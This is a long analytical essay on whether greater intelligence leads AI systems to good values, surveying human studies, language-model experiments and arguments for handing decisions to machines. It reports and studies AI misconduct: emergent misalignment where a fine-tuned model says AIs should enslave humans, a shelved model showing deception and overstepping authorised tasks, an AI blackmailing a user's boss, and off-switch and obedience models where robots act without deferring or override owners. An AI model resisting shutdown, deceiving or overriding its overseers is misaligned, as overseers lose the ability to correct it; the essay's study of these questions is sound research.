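When Southan shared *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the online forum LessWrong, several readers objected that Ronya's mistake happens on Monday night. One critic adapted another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she fails to do something she knows is necessary for a blue wall while she still wants one. The paper's answer is that she fails to get a blue wall only after she has stopped wanting it. The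 critic replies that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, and she fails to do that on the first day.

The critic seems right about agents that care how the world turns out. The machine that expects a million paperclips wants them to exist, even if it may want something else by then. V₀(*sₜ*) is the value of the world at time *t* by the machine's present goal, and Vₜ(*sₜ*) is its value by whatever goal the machine has at time *t*. A machine that maximises the expected sum of V₀(*sₜ*) will normally protect its present goal. Another reader noted that a machine that maximised the expected sum of Vₜ(*sₜ*) would try to give itself goals that were very easy to achieve.

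Some human goals, however, seem to fit the paper's argument. A student who plans to become a dentist may lose interest, and she has no obvious duty to guard against this today. But a father who wants his children to be safe would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about them. Southan thinks an AI's goals could in principle be like the student's, especially if the AI had no feelings. Whether they were would depend on how engineers built and trained it.

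Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and concludes only that AIs could change their goals without being instrumentally irrational, not that they will. This applies to good goals as much as to bad ones, so a machine could rationally give up morality to make paperclips, just as it could rationally do the reverse.

### Beliefs and values that change together

A machine's goals may not be neatly separable from its beliefs. Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI, rejects a neat division between the two in her "obliqueness" thesis, named after lines that are neither parallel nor at right angles. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, summarizes her view that some values depend on an agent's concepts and on the shortcuts a limited mind has to take, so they change as its thinking improves.

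A man whose final goal is to rid his country of witches would have to give up or reinterpret that goal if he learned that there are none. He might realise that he wanted to protect his neighbours from harm and take up medicine, or he might realise that he hated women who lived alone and carry on persecuting them on another pretext. Whether the change is for the better depends on what else he cares about.

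The essay goes further than Taylor, following the philosopher Nick Land. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that we should not expect realistic training and competition to produce one. Such a machine would have to keep track of what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and resist modifications that would make it more adaptable. It would also face rivals that put all their effort into becoming more capable.

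A machine that diverts even a little effort from growth could lose a long competition. Suppose two machines start with equal resources. One grows by 10% a year, and the other by 9% because it puts some of its effort into making paperclips. After a century the faster one is about two and a half times as large as the other, and after five centuries it is about 96 times as large.

A paperclip maximiser could avoid most of this disadvantage by making no paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. The essay argues that its goal probably would not survive so much learning and self-modification, and points out that the human desire for status has somehow led to rockets and abstract mathematics. The human example is weak evidence about machines, because people never set out to preserve the functions their drives evolved to serve, while a paperclip maximiser would be trying to preserve its goal.

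A commenter on the essay objected that ants do extremely well without being clever. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing ones might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with humans to run the world, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

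A defender of Bostrom can also reply that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones would win a competition. This is a fair defence of the thesis, but it doesn't answer the essay's forecast. A better objection to the forecast is that one machine might end the competition early by defeating all its rivals. The essay treats this as the central issue and argues that even a sole ruler would have to keep thinking hard to stay in power, but the machine could do that thinking in order to make paperclips.

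Miller and colleagues describe a harsher competition, in which many AIs with the same technology need the same scarce resources and can't agree to limit their rivalry, and falling even slightly behind is fatal. Under these conditions, each survivor has to give up nearly everything it originally cared about in favour of whatever helps it influence the others. Miller and colleagues compare this to a starving city where a wizard offers to end hunger for the 70% of people who injure themselves the most. Unless the inhabitants agree to hold back, they will injure themselves almost to death.

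Competition of this kind would change goals, but it favours whichever goals win. The essay says that the likely end point is the pursuit of ever more intelligence, rather than human morality or paperclips, and that this might be dangerous for people. It suggests that a universe of richer minds could still be valuable without humans at its centre. That may be true, but we would need a separate reason to expect the winning minds to be the ones worth having.

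### Where a machine's values come from

Heylighen, whose August 2026 paper traces values to evolution, is more hopeful. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in animals. An animal's dislike of bitter food, for instance, is also an implicit prediction that the food will make it ill. An animal's values often conflict, and Heylighen thinks this is an advantage, because a plan that is extreme by one standard tends to conflict with others.

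When asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, a language model that learned its values from human writing will draw on what people have written about materials and machinery. It will not propose human flesh as a raw material, he says, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

If Heylighen is right, the argument for goal preservation applies less clearly to such a machine, because it has many values, as an animal does, and no single goal to judge a change by. When its values conflicted, it might have to revise some of them, much as Petersen describes. But Heylighen's argument is about how a machine gets its values, and gives no reason to think greater intelligence would improve them. Language models learn from human writing, and on his own account natural selection also gave humans a drive for dominance, which he blames for wars, coups and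 poisonings.

Heylighen expects decent values to prevail because most authors write what their readers will find acceptable. But he also says that an AI trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and that developers have to train models not to do such things. So he does not think learning from human writing alone is enough to prevent harmful plans.

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures a machine's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could settle almost anywhere. If moral truths exist and motivate every sufficiently intelligent agent, all paths lead to the same place. Paths may also settle in a moderate number of places, with a machine's final values depending on where it starts. Its makers would then have to start it close enough to a good end point, but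 wouldn't need to get its values exactly right.

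## What do people and present AI systems show about intelligence and values?

Suppose nine in ten highly intelligent minds had good values. This would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds are possible, because the tenth would still combine great intelligence with bad values. But someone deciding whether to trust the next highly intelligent mind she met would have some reason to expect it to have good values.

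The strength of that reason depends on why intelligence and good values go together. If intelligence itself produces good values, we can expect them in any very intelligent machine. But the two may go together as speed and good brakes do in cars. Fast cars tend to have better brakes because engineers fit them, and putting a racing engine in a family car would not make it stop sooner. If people likewise have to put good values into machines, we can expect them only in machines whose makers have succeeded in doing so.

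### Clever people and cooperation

More intelligent people cooperate more in some settings. For *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave university students an intelligence test and invited them back two days later to play games for money. Altogether 792 people took part. In the most relevant sessions, higher scorers played only with each other, as did lower scorers. Hardly anyone guessed how the experimenters had sorted them.

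The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 12 and the defector earned 50. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so pairs played four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. A player who always defected, against a partner who cooperated only in the first round, could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

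At first the two groups cooperated about equally often. With practice, the higher scorers came to cooperate 80–90% of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40%.

This is a large difference, but the higher scorers don't seem to have been any kinder. Intelligence seems to have helped them stick to a strategy that earned more points. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The lower scorers more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but risked losing many more in later rounds. The higher scorers were at least as ready to punish a partner who defected. When the chance of another round was only 50%, so that lasting cooperation was worth 96 points, compared with 75 for defecting from the start, both groups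 cooperated little, apart from one session of higher scorers.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers is less encouraging. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less able. In one version of another game, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best. A superintelligence would know that people were much less able. If it could also manage without their help, it would have little of the incentive that made the students cooperate.

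### Ethics professors

Perhaps people improve morally by thinking carefully about morality, rather than through general intelligence. Professional ethicists do this for a living. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compares ethicists with other professors, mostly philosophers with other specialities, on 18 measures of behaviour. The conference measures compare people at ethics sessions with people at other sessions. The table gives the percentage who fell short on some of the 18 measures.

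| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reply to an email that seemed to come from a student | 38% | 41% |
| Did not pay the fee for a conference where they appeared | 26% | 24% |
| Left a cup behind in a conference room | 17% | 18% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% |
| Reported giving less than 3% of their income to charity | 34% | 58% |
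| Average over 17 measures | 30.1% | 31.0% |

The large gap on charity is self-reported. When the researchers promised to give $10 to charity for each completed questionnaire, 59% of ethicists replied, the same as without the promise. Among the other philosophers, the promise raised the reply rate from 59% to 67%. Of the library books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books.

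The ethicists did hold more demanding moral views. Sixty percent of them thought it was bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. On a secondary measure, ethicists were also more likely to say they never ate such meat. But Schwitzgebel and Rust found no general tendency for ethicists to live up to their principles more or less than the other professors did.

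Most of these measures concern small matters, and ethicists may still be better at resisting tyrants or more patient with their children. All the groups were also highly educated, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether intelligence or education improves people in general. But it is evidence against the hope that better moral reasoning reliably leads to better conduct. The imaginary professor who understands ethics perfectly and doesn't care about it is an extreme case, but a milder gap between moral views and conduct seems common.

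### Psychopaths and communities

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks intelligence and moral sensitivity may have a common root. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) cites as evidence research on psychopaths, who respond poorly to moral considerations. They also have serious problems with attention and self-control and are bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves. These weaknesses help explain why they find it hard to stick to long-term plans.

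However, Wonderly writes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that psychopaths typically do as well as other people or better on intelligence tests, and many are skilled manipulators. This is compatible with poor self-control, since a man can do well on a test and still ruin his life by acting on impulse. Poor self-control and moral indifference may occur together in psychopaths because of how human brains develop, so a machine might plan patiently for decades and still not care whom it hurt.

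Railton's second argument, which doesn't depend on psychopaths, is that trust and fairness would help a group of machines become more intelligent. He accepts that intelligent, ruthless people can do well by exploiting others, but says this is different from building a community that is good at gaining knowledge. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely sooner than one in which each car used its data to gain an advantage over the others.

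This is a good reason to expect intelligent machines to cooperate with each other, but they need not cooperate with outsiders. Members of a price-fixing cartel also have to trust each other, and their customers don't benefit from that trust. Dung also notes that Railton's claims allow for an immoral superintelligence. At most, his claims suggest that such a machine is unlikely to arise by default.

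### Scientists under Nazism

Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?* while working on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but thinks that separating intelligence from goals normally takes effort. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He argues from history that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

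He describes the Second World War as an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis. In his view, most academics who became Nazis were second-rate and resented better colleagues, such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, who despised Hitler's ideas. He thinks the Allies attracted many of the best scientists partly because their side was more moral, and that this helped them win.

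Readers of Aaronson's blog replied with counterexamples. Fritz Haber, a great chemist, developed poison gas for Germany in the First World War. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson made important contributions to statistics but also promoted eugenics and racist theories. Talented German engineers built rockets with slave labour from concentration camps. Another reader pointed out that the Red Army did most of the fighting against the Nazis, on behalf of a dictator who had purged intellectuals. Aaronson answered that the Allies still had the better scientists. He conceded that kindness seems unrelated to intelligence, but thinks intelligent people are better at making morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations.

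Figures for a whole group show how common each type was better than a list of names, since either side can add more names. Schneider, Wolters and Seifert (2025), in *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology*, searched German and Austrian archives and found that 63% of the directors belonged to the Nazi party or another Nazi organisation between 1933 and 1945. The historian Michael Kater estimated that about 45% of all German doctors joined the party. The figures are not quite comparable, because the first includes other organisations, but these leading scientists were clearly not much more resistant than ordinary doctors.

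The regime also influenced who held these posts. It expelled nine directors whom it classed as "non-Aryan", and 22 of the 27 directors appointed during the period were party members. So the 63% doesn't show that eminent pharmacologists were especially drawn to Nazism. The expulsions also weaken Aaronson's argument, because many of the scientists who helped the Allies had fled the Nazi persecution of Jews and had no real choice of sides.

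Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more generally in the comments that all this evidence is about humans, who share most of their emotions and much of their culture. Reflection might lead people towards similar values because they start out similar, and a very different mind might reach different values. Aaronson agreed that his evidence was all about humans and said he had nothing else to go on. He expected future AIs to be more like the models behind ChatGPT, which learn about the world and about how to behave at the same time. Researchers have since tested many such models.

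### Larger models and human moral judgements

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared the moral choices of language models with those of people. The human data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when someone has to die. Takemoto gave up to 10,000 similar dilemmas to each of 75 models or versions of models. The largest had several thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest.

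The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the ages of the people, how many there were and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how strongly it affected a model's choices. The distance between a model and the human average is then

D = √( Σ (*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)² )

Here *mᵢ* is the effect of factor *i* on the model's choices, *hᵢ* is its effect on people's choices, and Σ sums over the nine factors. A model that weighed every factor exactly as people do on average would have a distance of zero.

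Larger models were closer to people. Distance fell roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and one a thousand times as large was about half as far away. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer. Takemoto estimates that extended reasoning reduced the distance by about 30% for a model with a billion parameters and by about 9% for one with a hundred billion.

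So more capable models seem to match human moral judgements better, at least in this kind of dilemma. But the human average is a doubtful standard of goodness. People in the Moral Machine experiment tended to favour those of high social status over those of low status, so a model could move closer to them by giving less weight to the lives of homeless people. Takemoto notes that the participants were mostly from Western countries and that the distance between model and human preferences does not measure agreement with any universal moral standard. A model's answer to a hypothetical question also shows only that it can produce the judgement, and it may behave differently when it has a task to finish.

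In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) argue that the link between capability and human-like moral judgement results largely from deliberate and expensive safety work. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers and hire testers to provoke bad behaviour so that they can correct it. Myers and Everett say that an equally capable model without such training does not match human moral views as well.

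Takemoto's study can't test this directly because he mostly chose models that developers had trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Raw models, which have learned only to continue text, often give unusable answers. One of his results counts against the simplest version of the training explanation. If only improvements in training mattered, newer models should do better than older ones of the same size, and he found no sign of this. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear. Perhaps size and training both matter, because a more capable model learns more from the same moral training. If so, it might also learn more from bad training.

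Studies of this kind also miss models that developers hold back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. If companies release only the capable models that behave well enough, outsiders will see a closer link between capability and good behaviour than really exists.

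### Do models converge on the same values?

If intelligence leads towards moral truth, very capable models should come to agree with each other. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such agreement in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then inferred from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models chose more consistently, and their preferences were more alike.

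But some of these shared preferences were ugly. Some models' choices implied that they valued lives in certain countries above lives in others, or their own well-being above that of some humans. If the results are sound, they show that models can converge on bad values. The models had learned from much the same text, which could explain the agreement.

The results may not be sound. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences language models express can change considerably with small changes in how researchers present the questions. Forced choices are a particular problem because a model that has to choose between saving a person in one country and a person in another cannot answer that the two lives matter equally. A slight bias in how it picks answers may then look like a moral ranking. This criticism equally weakens both the evidence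 that models have ugly values and the evidence that they have stable values on which to converge.

### Changing a model's values by training

Comparing large and small models leaves several explanations open, so it is more informative to change one model's training slightly and see whether its values change. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, did this with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. They trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for computer code with code that has a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

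The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, hardly changed after the same training, so GPT-4o's greater ability did not protect it. In another test, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but a model trained on these examples did not become hostile.

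This training was not meant to make GPT-4o less intelligent, yet it made the model's answers much worse morally. This is stronger evidence than any imaginary paperclip maximiser that people can build a capable model with bad values, or at least one that often acts as if it had them. But the result suggests that a model's values are hard to change one at a time. The model seems to have learned something more general than a habit of writing bad code, perhaps that it was the sort of assistant that harms people, so it may be difficult to build a language model that deceives programmers but is otherwise kind.

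If bad behaviour can spread in this way, good behaviour might too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test that used fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful, because it raised the model's test score without improving its results in separate audits.

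However, good behaviour does not always spread. Lindsey (December 2026), writing for the Anthropic researchers who study models' inner workings, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So developers can change a capable model's values for better or worse, but they cannot yet predict how far a change will spread.

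Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward, provides similar evidence. Dung points out that engineers can train such a system to pursue almost any reward that doesn't come too rarely. Some programs trained on video games have learned to keep scoring by going round in circles for ever, instead of playing the game as its designers intended. These programs became very skilled at something pointless, and more skill would only have made them better at it.

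Dung acknowledges that these examples have limits. A video game requires a narrow set of abilities, and nobody knows whether engineers could produce a superintelligence's much broader abilities with an equally wide range of rewards. It is also less clear what counts as the final goal of a language model, which learns mostly by predicting text before any reinforcement begins.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

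Many people seem to expect a more intelligent machine to have better motives. Myers and Everett tested this in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, most of them British. In one study, people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, with either very high or very low intelligence. They rated the more intelligent versions as more moral, and intelligence accounted for about 12% of the variation in moral ratings.

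"Moral" might just mean good at working out what is right, which people could reasonably expect of an intelligent machine. Later studies therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and explaining judgements, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. Myers and Everett also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were.

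In one of these studies, 362 people rated a version of Tom or OmegaAI with very low intelligence, then gave new ratings after reading that a breakthrough had made him or it superhumanly intelligent. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI, while ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 and 1.75. The standardised effects on motivation were 0.56 for Tom and 1.07 for OmegaAI, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Trust in OmegaAI rose by a similar amount (1.05), but trust in Tom hardly changed (0.12).

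A final study asked 365 people directly what the increase in intelligence would change. They expected it to make the AI more motivated to act morally (a standardised effect of 0.92), and they expected almost as large an effect for the man. So people seem to endorse the belief when asked about it.

A machine with very low intelligence hardly seems to want anything, so part of the effect may have arisen because people raised its score for motivation when they began to see it as having motives at all. This would help explain why the ratings rose less for Tom, a person who had motives from the start. Some participants may also have assumed that the AI's developers would make it behave ethically, although the story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence. Since the studies used short descriptions of imaginary agents, they do not show how people would treat a real machine.

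People also did not simply assume that an intelligent AI would be safe. In the study with 362 people, participants rated OmegaAI as slightly less dangerous after the breakthrough (−0.17), but in the final study they expected its danger to increase (0.46). People seem to have thought that a more intelligent AI would have better intentions but could also do more damage.

The belief that more intelligent AIs have better values may be roughly right about today's models, if safety training has made the most capable ones behave well. Myers and Everett worry that this belief could undermine itself, because people who think intelligence makes AI safe may stop demanding the safety work that produced the good behaviour, and governments may stop requiring it.

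## What is the case for handing major decisions to machines, and does doubt about their values defeat it?

If AIs behave well mainly because people train them to, people might be able to build machines that are good as well as clever, and then let them decide. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the fullest recent case for this in a June 2026 essay. He wants people to hand major decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to.

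### Virtue, competence and speed

He expects such AIs to surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Human virtues are limited, but he sees no comparable limit on how compassionate or honourable engineers could make a machine. He thinks current models are already friendlier and more reflective than people. He suspects that if Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

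Competence matters because a world with superintelligence would face unusually hard problems. For example, rivals might waste the resources of space by competing for them, and small groups might use future technology to threaten whole civilisations. Speed also matters, because some threats could develop before any cabinet could meet to discuss them.

The claims about competence and speed are fairly safe if we assume superintelligence will exist. The claim about virtue is less secure. A chatbot is under no pressure when it gives kind advice, whereas rivals, donors and the fear of losing office all test a president's principles. GPT-4o also gave friendly answers until researchers trained it on insecure code. In the comments on Adelstein's essay at Forethought, the research organisation where he wrote it, a reader asked how anyone could trust an AI to value life when it has no body and doesn't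 risk extinction. Adelstein replied that his claim is conditional and that people should hand over major decisions only if they have guarantees about this.

It may also be hard to make machines more virtuous without side effects. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) argues that machines built to correct some human moral errors may magnify others. People's partiality towards their own families, for instance, makes them neglect strangers, but it may also help them see why nobody should treat a child as a mere resource. A machine without partiality might avoid that neglect but also lack that insight.

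Arvan also imagines engineers who tell a machine to ignore any preference for making others suffer and define suffering by signs of distress such as screaming and weeping. The machine would plausibly try to free every prisoner and stop parents from sending naughty children to their rooms. Today's language models learn such concepts from examples and would probably avoid such a crude mistake, but Arvan also doubts that learned concepts are reliable enough.

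### Why the machines should change their minds

A virtuous, competent and fast AI could still serve the values of 2026 for ever. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would be terrible, and compares it to the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. Few societies have avoided cruelty that we now condemn, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to get everything right. He suggests that we may be badly wrong about wild animals, which make up nearly all sentient creatures and which most people have never thought about. If computers can have feelings, we might also neglect digital minds, which could eventually far outnumber humans.

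He compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, everyone uses resources according to the correct values. In a compromise world, everyone uses them according to a fair mixture of reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, like today's, no particular set of values guides how everyone uses resources. He guesses that a compromise world would have less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise one. He expects reflective AIs to bring about the optimal world if moral realism is true and the compromise world if it is false. He expects humans to bring about the unguided world.

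The estimates are so low because moral theories can assign vastly different values to the same future. Under totalism, a population's value is its total welfare, so the best world may contain huge numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. Under critical-level theories, an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. If most lives in the totalist's best world fall below that threshold, critical-level theorists may consider it worse than an empty world. A totalist, in turn, might give the best world by critical-level standards only about 1% of the value they think possible. Acting on a mistaken moral theory could therefore lose nearly all the value that was achievable.

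If there are no moral truths, he wants AIs to act like a parliament of the theories that people would hold after careful reflection. If half of people would become totalists, for example, totalism would get half the seats.

People could also let values drift. He thinks this would be almost as bad as locking in present values, because the values that lasted would be whichever ones spread best. In his view, either course would lose most of what the future could hold.

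These numbers are guesses, as he says, but the conclusion depends heavily on them. Suppose the optimal world is worth 100, the unguided world is worth 1 and a failed handover is worth nothing. Handover would then have the higher expected value even with only a 2% chance of producing the optimal world. If the numbers justify a 98% chance of losing everything, we should be suspicious of them. For one thing, a failed handover could be worth less than nothing, since a bad superintelligence might cause suffering on a huge scale.

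People can also wait. If a handover would have a 50% chance of success today and a 95% chance after thirty years of research, waiting gives about an 86% chance overall, even allowing for a 10% chance that the opportunity disappears in the meantime. So large estimates of what is at stake do not by themselves favour an early handover.

The choice between locking values in and letting them drift also leaves out the possibility that people improve their values by argument, as they did when they turned against slavery. He accepts that human decisions have improved but doubts that they will improve enough in time, because people often keep doing things they have learned are wrong. The study of ethics professors gives him some support, since the professors held more demanding views than their colleagues but didn't behave better overall. Wise advice from machines might change human conduct just as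 little.

### Six conditions

Before handing over most major decisions, he wants evidence that the AIs

1. have no hidden schemes, judging by how they behave when they have a real chance to misbehave, or by research on their inner workings;
2. are good at philosophy, want to find moral truths and sometimes hold moral views that people do not;
3. will go on revising their values and won't lock them in;
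4. have stable preferences that change only for good reasons;
5. are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, which for most decisions means far more intelligent than people;
6. have done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company, and then in a period when people make the big decisions in consultation with them.

He says that people should not hand over decisions until they are sure they have solved alignment, "unless the alternative is worse". A government that expected a rival to hand over first might decide that the alternative was worse and skip the tests. His argument from speed adds to the pressure, because faster events give people a stronger reason to let machines decide before anyone has finished checking them.

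The conditions are also in tension. One reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would endorse a morality that differed from ours. Suppose an AI with a good record proposes to spend a third of the world's income on the welfare of wild animals. This might be the independent moral judgement that the second condition requires, or it might be a sign of misalignment. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that alignment, as he describes it, mainly means not scheming, so an honest AI can disagree with us. That is a fair answer, but it means people could confirm that an AI is honest and still not know whether its values are good.

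The sixth condition has a different weakness. Running a company well shows that an AI is good at choosing means to a goal its owners mostly chose for it, but gives much less evidence about which goals the AI would choose for a society.

Someone who distrusts machines' values should therefore agree with him that people ought not to hand over major decisions now. The remaining dispute is over whether AIs could ever meet the conditions, and whether people should keep the power to overrule AIs that did. He also replies to people who fear that a handover would disenfranchise humans, and to those who care more about their own values than about the correct ones, but he needs those replies only if machines would decide better.

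### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

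In their game, a robot has a plan that affects a human. It aims to do whatever is best by her standards, but is unsure how much the plan is worth to her. It can carry out the plan without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling her the plan and letting her approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is

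0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If it defers to a human who knows exactly what the plan is worth to her, she will approve it if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad. The expected value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So the robot should defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, however confident it is, because the robot benefits from her knowledge without giving anything up.

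Now suppose she makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8

This is much less than 6, but it is still the best option. It stops being the best if the robot is 98% sure that the plan is good, as the table shows.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
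| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 30% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 98% | 0% | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 98% | 30% | 9.4 | 0 | 6.7 |

In the last row, the human would block 30% of good plans to catch some of the very few bad ones. With these payoffs and this human, the robot should defer only if its confidence is between about 46% and 82%. Below that range, it should switch itself off, because the harm from her mistaken approvals would outweigh the good from her correct ones. Above that range, it should act without deferring. If the robot is 98% sure, deferring is worthwhile only if she errs less than about 4% of the time.

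Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. In their game-theoretic model, a robot lets a human switch it off because the human has useful information about the value of the robot's plan. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more reliable than the human, and a superintelligence might eventually consider all of us as unreliable as the toddler.

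The reason to defer fades more slowly when mistakes are very harmful, as they often are in major decisions. If a bad plan loses 500 instead of 20, a robot that is 98% sure its plan is good can expect −0.2 from acting and about 3.9 from deferring to the human who errs 30% of the time. But if its confidence rises to 99.9%, acting is better again, with an expected value of about 9.5, compared with 6.8 for deferring.

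The 98% is also the robot's own estimate, which may be wrong. If only 60% of the plans it rates 98% likely to be good are good, and a bad one loses 20, acting on them yields −2 on average, when deferring would have yielded 1.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use. People deciding whether to remove the off switch therefore need their own evidence about how often the robot is right.

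A machine that tries to do what is objectively good has less reason to defer to humans than the robot in the game. The human in the game knows her own preferences better than the robot does, but she has no such advantage in judging whether it is good to create people whose lives are barely worth living. According to Forethought's notes on an interview with Adelstein, he leans towards asking AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to coincide in the end. An AI instructed this way would treat a human veto as one more fallible opinion about ethics.

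### When a disobedient machine is missing something

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what its owner wants from the series of orders she gives it. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if its owner never makes a mistake. If she does make mistakes, a robot that learns what she wants and sometimes disobeys can serve her better. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, although the robot also takes longer to learn what she wants.

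These results assume that the robot's model of its owner's preferences includes everything she cares about. A robot gardener might know only about safety, cost and fruit. If its owner orders it to leave a dead tree standing because her late husband planted it, no way of weighing those three things would justify the order, so the robot concludes that she has made a mistake and cuts the tree down. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots that ignored some relevant considerations could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots that included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

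They suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order but checks how often it would have obeyed on its own judgement. If it would have obeyed too rarely, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In the long run they want machines that decide intelligently when to obey, but for now they think machines should err on the side of obedience.

A superintelligence that rejected common moral opinions would raise the same difficulty. People might be wrong about wild animals, or the machine might not understand something that matters, as the gardener did not understand grief. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) point out that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong too, so human operators should not accept every refusal.

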